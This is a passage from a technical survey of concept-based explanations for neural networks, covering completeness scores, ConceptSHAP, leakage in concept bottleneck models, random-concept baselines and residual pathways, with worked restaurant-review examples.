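Here $y$ is the correct label, $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$ is the original predictor, and $\sup_g$ stands for the best possible map $g$. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as $g$, so poor training would make a vocabulary look less complete than it is.

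Take a predictor that labels 90% of reviews correctly on a two-way task where guessing gets 50%. If the concept scores alone give 86%, the completeness score is

$$\frac{0.86 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = \frac{0.36}{0.40} = 0.90$$

Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 0.96, and a vocabulary with no useful information would still get 0.56.

Yeh and colleagues keep $h$ instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores, so that the result depends on the predictor they want to explain and because training $g$ alone takes less computation. For networks that process graphs, *GCExplainer* (2021) takes the simpler approach of training a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the concepts, and reports the classifier's accuracy as the completeness score.

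On film reviews from IMDB, Yeh and colleagues reached a score of 0.97 with four concepts. The predictor's accuracy was about 0.9, so accuracy with the concepts alone must have been about 0.89. An algorithm found these concepts by searching for directions that made the score high, with an extra term that favoured coherent groups of phrases. People then had to work out what each direction meant.

Abraham and colleagues calculated the score for a fixed vocabulary, the four restaurant concepts in CEBaB, and got more than 0.9 for every text model they tested. They left out the threshold and fitted each direction to separate reviews that mention a concept from reviews that don't. Whether a review mentions the food is a poor guide to whether the diner liked it, so the four numbers probably contained more information than the concept names suggest.

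### When one missing concept takes the score to zero

Yeh and colleagues use exclusive or (XOR) to show why it isn't enough to list concepts that matter. Suppose there are $m$ concepts, each present or absent with probability one half, independently of the others. The predictor outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x) = c_1 \text{ XOR } c_2 \text{ XOR } \cdots \text{ XOR } c_m$$

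The score is 1 when the vocabulary contains all $m$ concepts, because together they fully determine the output, and 0 when it omits any one of them. For example, if there are three concepts and the first is present and the second absent, the output is 1 if the third is absent and 0 if it is present. The best guess from the first two concepts is therefore right half the time.

The predictor relies on each of the remaining $m - 1$ concepts as much as on the missing one, so a score of 0 isn't evidence that the named concepts are irrelevant to its output. A linear surrogate would fail even with the full list, because the output has no correlation with any single concept and least squares would give every concept a weight of zero. With that list, the completeness score can still reach 1 because $g$ and $h$ don't have to be linear.

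Few real predictors behave like this, but milder versions of the problem are easy to imagine. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) warn that several listed concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the critical one is still undiscovered. They suggest labelling more concepts if the completeness score is too low.

### ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among concepts

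A single number for the whole vocabulary doesn't show how much each concept contributes. Yeh and colleagues divide it with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Start with no concepts, add them one at a time, and record how much the score rises when each one joins. A concept's share, which they call ConceptSHAP, is its average rise over all possible orders:

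$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

$V$ is the vocabulary and $S$ is a set of concepts that doesn't include concept $i$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $i$.

The restaurant predictor from earlier shows how the split works. Its score was 0.5 × service + 1.0 × waiting time, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. Suppose both concepts are normally distributed, the predictor labels a review positive when its score is above zero, and these labels are always correct. Guessing from service alone is then right 80% of the time, and guessing from waiting time alone is right 90.5% of the time. After subtracting chance, the completeness scores are:

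| Vocabulary | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Service | 0.60 |
| Waiting time | 0.81 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Service raises the score by 0.60 if it is added first and by 0.19 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.395. Waiting time raises the score by 0.81 if added first and by 0.40 if added second, so its share is 0.605.

If the list omits waiting time, service gets the whole 0.60. The predictor hasn't changed, but the credit for service rises by half because it helps to predict the wait. ConceptSHAP therefore has its own form of misattribution, in which a listed concept gets credit that belongs to an omitted one.

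Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that has all of these properties:

- The shares add up to the total score.
- Two concepts that always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- A concept that never changes the score gets nothing.
- If you combine two scores in a weighted sum, the shares combine with the same weights.

In the XOR example with two concepts, each gets 0.5, although neither is useful without the other. Two duplicate concepts also get equal shares, although either would be enough alone.

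The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of the vocabulary. The four restaurant concepts have 16 subsets, but the 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in a classifier of animal photos have about 9 quadrillion, so large vocabularies require an approximation.

The film-review experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows that a concept's share can differ from its effect on the output. One of the two negative concepts, with a share of 0.280, contained direct criticism, with words like "worst" and "awful". The other, with a share of 0.306, contained weaker signs of disapproval, such as "not" and "even". They then added five typical phrases from one concept at a time to the end of every test review. The average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with the direct criticism and to 0.364 with the weaker phrases. They suggest that the second concept has the larger share because it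 identifies mildly negative reviews that the first one misses.

The four shares in that experiment add up to 0.90, although they should add up to 0.97 under the first property. The gap could arise if the score with no concepts wasn't exactly zero, or if separate training runs gave slightly different scores.

Abraham and colleagues adapted ConceptSHAP to predict the effects of the edits in CEBaB, replacing accuracy with class probabilities. For BERT's five-star predictions, its Euclidean error was 1.25, compared with 0.94 for random guessing. The comparison puts ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage because it has no access to whether an edit made a concept better or worse, but it does confirm that a concept's share of the completeness score is a poor substitute for the effect of changing that concept.

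### A formula for one concept

With a single two-valued concept and a two-way predictor, there is no need to train $g$. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, code the concept $c(x)$ and the predictor's output, which they write as $h(x)$, as +1 or −1. They also replace the correct label with the predictor's own output. The accuracy in the top half of the completeness ratio then becomes

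$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell \in \{-1, +1\}} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell)$$

This is the accuracy of a majority vote. For each value of the concept, the best guess is the output the predictor gives more often, and the absolute value measures how uneven the split between outputs is.

In the restaurant example, let $c(x)$ be +1 for better-than-average service and −1 otherwise. The predictor is positive for 80% of reviews in the first group and negative for 80% in the second, so the two averages are 0.6 and −0.6. Each group contains half the reviews:

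$$S = 0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = 0.80$$

Subtracting chance and dividing by 0.50 again gives a score of 0.60. The score also depends heavily on the baseline, since a predictor that labeled 90% of reviews positive regardless of service would have $S = 0.90$.

Feng and colleagues interpret the completeness score as a measure of sufficiency, or how far knowing the concept determines the prediction. They contrast it with TCAV, an older method that measures how often a small move along a concept's direction raises the score for a class. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the last layer, a version of TCAV measures necessity, or how consistently the concept is present when the predictor chooses the class. For example, showing a cheetah is sufficient for an image to be labelled "cat family" but not necessary, because an image of a lion also gets that label.

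### Accuracy on labels or agreement with the predictor?

Feng and colleagues changed the labels because, for example, whether someone later repaid a loan doesn't matter for finding out whether their profession influenced the loan decision. The original score uses the correct labels, so it measures whether the concepts support predictions as accurate as the predictor's, though they may not be the same predictions.

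In the earlier example, the predictor was 90% accurate and the concept-based version was 86% accurate, which gives a completeness score of 0.90 regardless of how much their mistakes overlap. If the concept-based version repeats all the predictor's mistakes and adds some of its own, the two disagree on 4% of reviews. If they never misclassify the same review, they disagree on 24%.

Measuring agreement avoids this ambiguity and requires the predictor's outputs instead of correct labels. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) describes one such measure from ICE, a method that discovers concepts in image classifiers. ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts, passes them through the rest of the network, and counts how often the top class stays the same. Kumar and Ahuja argue that neither this measure nor Yeh and colleagues' score tests the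 explanation a person would see, because both ignore the importance assigned to each concept.

Completeness can also be measured with a surrogate model that people can read. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) predict concept values from a network's layers, then fit a decision tree or logistic regression that predicts the network's own outputs from those values. They call a network "concept-decomposable" if this two-step model approximates it well. The method needs concept labels for only some of the data, and 100 labelled examples were enough for it to work well on synthetic images of simple shapes.

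Agreement on the top class still misses changes in confidence. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the outputs themselves. Their model completeness error is the smallest typical gap between the predictor's outputs and any function of the concepts:

$$\text{MCE} = \inf_{q}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|f(x) - q(C(x))\|^2\big]}$$

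$C(x)$ is the list of concept values, and $q$ can be any function of them. An error of zero means the concepts are complete. When service is the only concept named for the restaurant predictor, the best $q$ is 1.1 × service. Its error is 0.8, the size of the leftover term $\gamma r$ in the omitted-variable formula. This is substantial compared with the standard deviation of the predictor's score, which is 1.36.

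Trying every possible function is impractical, so Kůr and colleagues give an upper limit. If a decoder can rebuild the activations from the concepts, the error is at most the rebuilding error multiplied by $L$, the most that the rest of the network can amplify a change:

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{rebuilding error}$$

The fidelity error is the typical gap between the original outputs and those from the rebuilt activations. In tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, it was about a quarter or a tenth of the upper limit, depending on the layer. Training new functions to predict the outputs reduced the error by at most about 9%, so passing the rebuilt activations through the original network added little error. These tests used automatically discovered concepts, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether people can understand them.

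### How much information is left in the input?

A different approach drops the predictor and considers only the data. Let $X$ be the review, $C$ the true values of the named concepts and $Y$ the correct label. The vocabulary is complete for the task if

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$$

If a concept vocabulary is complete, then once you know the concepts, reading the review gives you no further information about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that most concept-based models implicitly assume that the input adds almost no information about the label beyond the concepts.

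A predictor can rely on a concept that is irrelevant to the correct label, as in the arthritis example. A vocabulary that is complete for the task can therefore omit concepts needed to explain the predictor.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the condition into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)}$$

This score is the information that the concepts give about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input together give about it. The ratio is 1 exactly when the condition holds. In the XOR example with one concept missing, the numerator is zero and the denominator is one bit, so this score also falls to 0.

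The two scores can disagree because accuracy measures only whether the best guess is right. Suppose reviews describe good and bad service equally often, and the service matches the label 80% of the time. Half of the good-service reviews and half of the bad-service reviews also describe a wait that fits the service, and in those the service always matches the label. In the rest, it matches 60% of the time. The best guess is always the label that matches the service, so adding the wait leaves accuracy at 80%, and the accuracy-based score for service alone is 1.

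But if we also know the wait, we can tell which guesses are certain and which are little better than a coin flip. Service alone gives 0.28 bits of information about the label, while service and the wait together give 0.51 bits. Havasi and colleagues' measure is therefore 0.54, which correctly indicates that service alone is incomplete.

Calculating these quantities directly from text or images is rarely possible. Havasi and colleagues estimate them with a bottleneck model that has a side channel, a set of extra learned variables $z$ that carry other information from the input. They compare the probability that the model gives to the correct label with and without that information:

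$$\mathcal{C} \approx \frac{H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid c)]}{H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y \mid c, z)]}$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. If the side channel fails to capture some useful information, the denominator of the completeness score is too small and the vocabulary looks more complete than it is.

They tested the measure by training with only some of the available concepts. One task was to predict hospital patients' warning scores, which range from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The other was to identify bird species from photographs, using the 112 attributes in the original work on concept bottlenecks. On both tasks, completeness rose towards 1 as they added groups of concepts.

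### Training on the true concept labels

The simplest test of a vocabulary is to train a classifier to predict the task labels from the true concept labels and measure its accuracy. This does not require access to the predictor. The classifier is the second half of an independently trained bottleneck, and its accuracy estimates how well anyone could do the task from the listed concepts.

Havasi and colleagues compared this accuracy with their own measure and found that the two can disagree. On the bird images, their measure reached 1 while the classifier was still improving with each new group of concepts. They explain that a label can describe something the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a bird's belly. This is likely in their data, because they gave every image of a species the attributes that most images of that species have. Such a label helps a classifier that receives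 it, but leaving it out doesn't make the vocabulary incomplete for a model that sees only the photograph.

The accuracy of a whole bottleneck model is a less reliable measure of completeness, because information can leak through its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga varied the number of concepts on the same bird dataset and found that having few concepts reduced accuracy more in models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones.

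*CBM-Bench* (2026) uses "completeness" in yet another sense. It ranks a bottleneck's learned concepts by how much masking each one changes the score for the correct class. It then removes them in that order, or restores them from a fully masked start, and tracks performance. A model does well if a few concepts supply most of the evidence. The test needs no concept labels, but it can't reveal an omitted concept, because restoring every concept in a strict bottleneck always recovers its full performance.

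| Measure | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score of Yeh and colleagues | Share of the predictor's above-chance accuracy that concept scores recover | Correct labels, the predictor's activations, a trained map |
| ConceptSHAP | Each concept's average contribution to that score | A score for every subset, or an approximation |
| Agreement | How often concepts reproduce the predictor's chosen class | Concept values and the predictor's outputs |
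| Model completeness error | Smallest typical gap between the predictor's outputs and any function of the concepts | Concept values and the predictor's outputs |
| $I(Y; X \mid C)$ | Information about the label left in the input once the concepts are known | True concept and task labels, a way to estimate information |
| Measure of Havasi and colleagues | Share of the available information about the label that the concepts hold | The same labels and a side-channel model |
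| Classifier on true concepts | How well the concepts predict the correct label | True concept and task labels |
| Deletion and insertion | How few concepts carry a bottleneck's evidence | A bottleneck model and task labels |

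## What can a high completeness score hide?

A vocabulary can get a high completeness score without containing the concepts a predictor relies on, because a concept can help predict an output without influencing it.

### A stand-in for the real cause

Suppose the restaurant predictor ignores service and scores reviews on waiting time alone. Suppose also that the two correlate at 0.95 in the available reviews, with both on a standard scale. If the vocabulary includes service but not waiting time, the omitted-variable formula gives service a weight of

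$$0 + 1.0 \times 0.95 = 0.95$$

and the surrogate explains 0.95², or 90%, of the variance in the predictor's score. The predictor's true reliance on service is zero. If both concepts are normally distributed and the predictor always labels reviews correctly as positive or negative, guessing from service alone is right 90% of the time, for an accuracy-based completeness score of 0.80.

A counterfactual edit that improves only the service, by one standard deviation, exposes the error. The surrogate predicts that the predictor's score will rise by 0.95, but the score doesn't change.

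Yeh and colleagues write that, intuitively, complete concepts "can fully explain the prediction of the underlying model". That holds only if explaining an output means being able to predict it. Their formal definition concerns only whether the concept scores are sufficient.

Bird classifiers can score a concept using a different part of the bird from the one the concept describes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, computed each concept score from a small patch of the photograph to trace which part of the bird it came from. When they trained on labels that are identical for every bird of a species, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came from the head. They also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. When they covered a body part in the photographs,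 the model's scores for that part's concepts barely changed.

In text, a concept can be easy to detect from a model's activations before any of the model's layers have run. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts in the language model Llama 3 8B. A probe for ambition was 87% accurate on the average of the word vectors that enter the first layer. Those vectors reflect the words in the text, so the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the model uses the concept of ambition.

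### Right equally often, but about different reviews

A concept-based version can get a perfect completeness score, measured against the correct labels, and still disagree with the predictor. If both are 90% accurate on a two-way task, the completeness score is 1.00, yet they may agree on only 80% of reviews.

In that case, the concept-based version gives the correct label for every input the predictor gets wrong. Suppose the predictor wrongly marks down reviews by diners who waited a long time and didn't mind. The map $g$, which turns concept scores back into activations, is trained on the correct labels, so its training doesn't push it to reproduce those mistakes. The explanation then describes a different model from the one under audit, and it fails on the reviews an auditor would most want to understand. The formula even allows a score above 1, which would mean that the concept-based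 version is more accurate than the predictor.

The possible disagreement grows with more classes. Suppose a five-way predictor is 70% accurate, roughly BERT's level on the CEBaB restaurant reviews. Chance accuracy is 20%, so a completeness score of 0.90 means that predictions made from the concepts are 65% accurate. If the original predictor and the concept-based version never made a mistake on the same review, they would agree on only 35% of reviews. The real figure is probably much higher, because both versions share the last part of the network, but this can't be confirmed from the score.

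Measuring agreement with the predictor, as ICE does, avoids this problem. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use a similar measure for bottleneck models with a residual pathway. They make each prediction with and without the information from that pathway and report how often the two match. An auditor could also report agreement separately for inputs the predictor gets wrong.

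### Concept scores that carry more than their names

Leakage can also raise the score. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage can occur even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. They used images of handwritten digits, with every 4 and 5 removed, and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers trained a network to predict the two concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

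A probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance contains information about the image's overall shape, which the second network used. Sequential training didn't prevent this, even though the first network never saw the task labels.

Another of their experiments omits a concept directly. Three independent yes/no concepts determine a label, which is positive when at least two are "yes". The true values of two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because the label is certain when they match but has even odds when they differ. Yet a jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts exceeded 90% accuracy at suitable settings. Compared with a perfect predictor, the true values would get a completeness score of 0.50, and the bottleneck's continuous concept scores would get more than 0.80. Each of the two concept scores contained information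 about the missing concept. The learned weights also no longer matched the concepts' true importance.

The amount of leakage depends on design choices as well as on the concepts. In a synthetic task where the true concept values gave 74.5% accuracy, Mahinpei and colleagues got 95.9% from unbounded concept scores and 89.5% from scores limited to between 0 and 1. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that unbounded scores have too much capacity for yes/no concepts and may encourage leakage. Researchers disagree about whether leakage is harmful, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends some forms of it, but it always makes a completeness score harder to interpret.

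Researchers have proposed several tests for it:

- Replace the continuous scores with yes/no values and see how much accuracy falls. Mahinpei and colleagues treat a large drop as a sign that the vocabulary needs revising.
- Keep only the concepts least correlated with the task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the second does much better, the scores leak.
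- Shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does. The labels now mean nothing, so accuracy above chance indicates leakage.
- Replace the model's concept scores with the true values. Accuracy should rise or stay the same. In the same paper, it fell sharply for a label-free bottleneck, a design that gets its concept labels from CLIP.

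The discrepancy can be large on the bird dataset. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on human annotations of each photograph and got at most 37.5% accuracy, whereas reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the annotations are noisy and a photograph contains finer detail than a yes/no label. But when they restricted a model to small image patches, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information about the species came from outside the patches that should show each concept.

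### How well do random concepts do?

If a meaningless vocabulary scores as well as a carefully chosen one, the score is not evidence that the vocabulary was well chosen. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether this happens, again with odd and even digits. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of possible images and defined each "concept" by which side of a boundary an image was on.

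| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels directly was 99% accurate. Yes/no values limit the leak but don't stop it, since the answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image reveal a lot about it.

Recent studies of larger image models found similar results. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck reached 90% accuracy with 64 random concepts, while the paper's own hierarchical design reached 75%. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues found that meaningful concepts were only marginally better than random directions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, when the vocabularies were the same size (*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026).

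They also prove that random directions can be enough to recover everything. Suppose a network's activations $a$ vary in only $m$ independent directions, given by the columns of a matrix $U$. Take at least $m$ random directions, the rows of a matrix $P$, and let the concept scores be $c = Pa$. Then

$$a = U(PU)^{+}c$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. This formula rebuilds the activations exactly. It could serve as the map $g$ in a completeness score, and the rest of the network would then reproduce every original prediction. A long enough list of directions would get a score of 1 whatever names anyone gave them. The threshold that Yeh and colleagues apply to their concept scores discards some of the information, so exact recovery isn't guaranteed for their version.

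Even a few meaningless concepts can predict the class if the way they are labelled reveals it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the concept names in an image bottleneck with meaningless text, and the model could still predict correctly from one or two concepts. The original pipeline looks for each concept only in images of that concept's class, so the label reveals the class. Looking for every concept in every image removes that source of leakage.

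Most of these tests use images. The closest equivalent on text is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and researchers treat those features as candidate concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with parts frozen at random values, then measured how well the single best feature detected a given concept, such as a text's sentiment or news topic.

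In one comparison on the language model Gemma 2, a fully trained set of features scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. A set with random feature directions also scored 0.70, but training still shaped when each feature responded. A set whose responses were determined by random projections, which is closer to a random vocabulary, scored 0.65. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. A vocabulary of four concepts chosen in advance doesn't have that advantage, so this warning applies mainly to vocabularies selected from huge, automatically generated lists.

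Their synthetic test bears more directly on completeness. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, which they activated at widely varying rates. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly those that activated most often.

Some methods do better against random controls. When *What are They Thinking?* randomised the activations or the concept labels, the probes' accuracy fell to about 50%. This rules out a probe that can fit anything, but it doesn't show whether a different set of meaningful concepts would have done just as well.

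### A trained map and a familiar test set

The completeness score uses the best map $g$ that training can find, so a more flexible $g$ can only raise its theoretical value. A flexible map can capture interactions between concepts that a linear map would miss. But it can also use small differences in a "service" score that have nothing to do with service, and it can correct for concept scores that don't measure what their names suggest.

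Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how accurate a trained classifier can be when its concept scores are inaccurate. Their images show simple objects in 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture, so the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. In one test, they learned the concept directions from visually unrelated pictures. A classifier trained on the resulting concept scores was 100% accurate, but the correct rule applied to the same scores was only 21% accurate. In another test, an object detector supplied the concept labels. The trained classifier was again 100% accurate, while the correct rule was 4% accurate, close to the 3% expected by chance.

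Systematic mistakes in the labels caused the damage, while random ones didn't matter much. With a quarter of the true labels randomly altered, the correct rule was still 98% accurate.

Nobody knows a correct rule for turning restaurant concepts into star ratings. An auditor could instead fit $g$ to human concept labels, freeze it, and feed it the concept scores in use. A large fall in accuracy would mean that the trained map had been using information other than the labelled concepts.

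The choice of test reviews matters as well. The correlation of 0.95 between service and waiting time is a fact about one set of reviews. Suppose a restaurant guide makes several places with excellent staff famous, queues grow, and the correlation falls to 0.5. The old surrogate, 0.95 × service, would then explain

$$1 - (1 + 0.95^2 - 2 \times 0.95 \times 0.5) \approx 0.05$$

or 5% of the variance instead of 90%. Below a correlation of about 0.48, it would do worse than predicting the same score for every review. Recomputing completeness on reviews where the named concepts and their usual companions come apart would expose the problem, though someone has to find or write those reviews. An average over ordinary reviews also gives almost no weight to behaviour that rare inputs trigger.

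### High completeness, poor estimates in CEBaB

CEBaB allows a check on text because it has both human edits and a completeness score, which was above 0.9 for every predictor. The table gives the errors Abraham and colleagues found for the explanation methods on BERT's five-star predictions, where lower is better. A direction error of 1 means the estimated and measured effects point in unrelated directions.

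| Method | Euclidean error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner surrogate | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Different review with the same labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Difference in average predictions | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guessing | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

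INLP removes a concept from the activations by repeatedly deleting the directions that reveal it, and CausaLM trains a second language model to forget the concept. Every row uses the same vocabulary, but the Euclidean error ranges from 0.74 to 1.25. On the five-star task, ConceptSHAP had the largest Euclidean error for all four predictors, though it beat random guessing on size.

ConceptSHAP doesn't use the direction of each edit, but that can't fully explain its errors, because INLP doesn't use it either and had the lowest direction error for BERT. The errors also don't prove that a concept is missing, because a method can estimate effects incorrectly even with a perfect concept vocabulary.

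The third row is more informative about the vocabulary because its Euclidean error is the average distance between BERT's outputs for two reviews with matching labels. If the labels determined the output, this distance would be zero. It is 0.81, compared with 1.41 between two fully confident predictions of different ratings. The distance falls to 0.19 when BERT only classifies reviews as positive or negative.

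The four labels therefore nearly determine whether BERT classifies a review as positive, but they are far from determining how many stars it predicts. Some of the distance comes from mistakes by the classifier that assigned the labels. The rest must come from things the labels omit, such as how good the food was or how long the diner waited. A completeness score above 0.9 is compatible with this because Abraham and colleagues computed it from four continuous scores and measured accuracy against the correct ratings. They don't report a score for four random directions, which would be a useful comparison.

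### What does a low score establish?

A low score is better evidence than a high one. A score clearly below 1 means that something other than the named concepts affects the predictor's output, provided that the concept values are accurate and the training of $g$ succeeded. If the output depended only on the named concepts, $g$ could take each combination of concept values and return the activations of any review with those values, and the rest of the network would produce the predictor's usual output. The concept-based version would then match the predictor everywhere, and the completeness score would be at least 1.

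A complete vocabulary can score lower if the direction for "service" is badly fitted, a threshold discards useful values or the map is poorly trained. An auditor can check for these problems by trying larger maps and comparing the concept scores with human labels. If the score stays low, the vocabulary is missing something, though the named concepts may still matter a great deal, as in the exclusive-or example.

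Defenders of the measure can reply that it was never meant to be used alone, since Yeh and colleagues present it as an addition to earlier methods for finding concepts. On this view, completeness is a requirement that a vocabulary must meet before anyone interprets its weights, and edits then test whether the predictor uses each concept. This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a high score makes an explanation correct.

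They can also point out that a small vocabulary with discrete values can leak little information. Four concepts with three values each allow only 81 combinations, far too few to rebuild a network's activations. If such a vocabulary reproduces nearly all of a predictor's outputs on varied reviews, hidden information in the scores is unlikely to be the reason. This defence doesn't rule out stand-ins, however. With the correlation of 0.95, a single yes/no value for service would match the predictor's label on 90% of reviews even though the predictor ignores service.

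## How do residual pathways carry what the vocabulary misses?

A residual pathway lets a model use information from the input that none of its named concepts represents. A strict bottleneck computes its output from the concepts alone, $\hat{y} = h(g(x))$. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, describe a more general form, which in the same notation is

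$$\hat{y} = h(g(x), r(x))$$

where $r(x)$ is a list of numbers with no labels and no names. For restaurant reviews, $g$ would give the scores for food, service, ambiance and noise, and training could put waiting time, price or anything else that helps to predict the rating into $r$. If $r$ has length zero, the model is an ordinary bottleneck again.

The formula allows $r$ to carry service as well, so a model could predict ratings from $r$ without using its concept scores. The designs differ in how they combine the two inputs and in what they do, if anything, to keep the residual from replacing the concept scores.

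### Extra units beside the concepts

The simplest design, a hybrid bottleneck, adds unlabelled units to the concept layer. The named units learn from concept labels, the extra ones learn only from errors on the final task, and the next layer takes both kinds of unit as input. Later papers credit the idea to Mahinpei and colleagues.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, added 144 unlabelled concepts to the usual 112 for the bird photographs. The error rate fell from 19.9% to 17.7%. With only 16 extra concepts, it fell to 18.3%. Their model also computes new concept weights for every image, which an ordinary bottleneck doesn't do, so the extra concepts may not account for all of the improvement.

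Those units may not have carried an omitted concept either, because the true values of the 112 named concepts already identify the species perfectly. The units more likely made up for mistakes in reading the named concepts from the photographs. A residual pathway can both carry omitted concepts and correct such mistakes, so we can't tell from a gain in accuracy which it did.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that setting a hybrid bottleneck's concepts to their true values had little effect on its accuracy. After several corrections, the hybrids were less accurate than bottlenecks with no extra units. The tests used the birds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. These hybrids had far more unnamed units than named ones. In one test with 28 concepts, 420 of the layer's 448 units had no name.

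*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports a similar insensitivity. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no substantially lowered a plain bottleneck's accuracy on the birds but barely changed that of the hybrids. On synthetic images whose concepts carried no information about the class, the hybrids did no worse than an ordinary network. So a hybrid can predict well while making little use of the concepts it displays.

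### Fitting what the concepts leave over

The hybrid post-hoc bottleneck gives the concepts first claim on the prediction. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, build it from a network that someone has already trained:

1. For each concept, fit a boundary in the network's activations between images that show the concept and images that don't. They used 50 pairs of images per concept.
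2. Score each new image by how far its activations $\phi(x)$ extend in the direction perpendicular to that boundary. These scores are $g(x)$.
3. Fit a sparse linear model $h$ that predicts the class from the scores.
4. Freeze $g$ and $h$, and fit a linear function $r$ of the activations to reduce the error that remains:

$$\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)) + r(\phi(x)),\; y\big)\big]$$

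Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss and $y$ is the correct label. The table compares the result with the original network. CIFAR-10 is a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The figures for skin lesions are ranking scores, on which random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
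| Bird species | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The recovery on the CIFAR tasks would be possible with any concepts, even meaningless ones. The original classifier and $h(g(x))$ are both linear functions of the activations, so some linear $r$ equals the difference between them exactly. The useful figure is therefore the accuracy with the concepts alone. On CIFAR-100, this rose from 52.0% to 60.0% when Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the 170 general concepts with 527 chosen for its classes.

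Because the concept weights are frozen, the residual can't change them. If the third step gives service a weight of 1.1 because waiting time is missing, the weight is still 1.1 after the fourth step. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that a concept's net effect may differ from its weight once the residual is present, and that the weights may not reflect causal effects even without it.

The residual also has no influence on how far the class scores move when someone corrects a concept. With $h$ linear, with weights $w$, changing the concept scores from $c$ to $c'$ changes the total by

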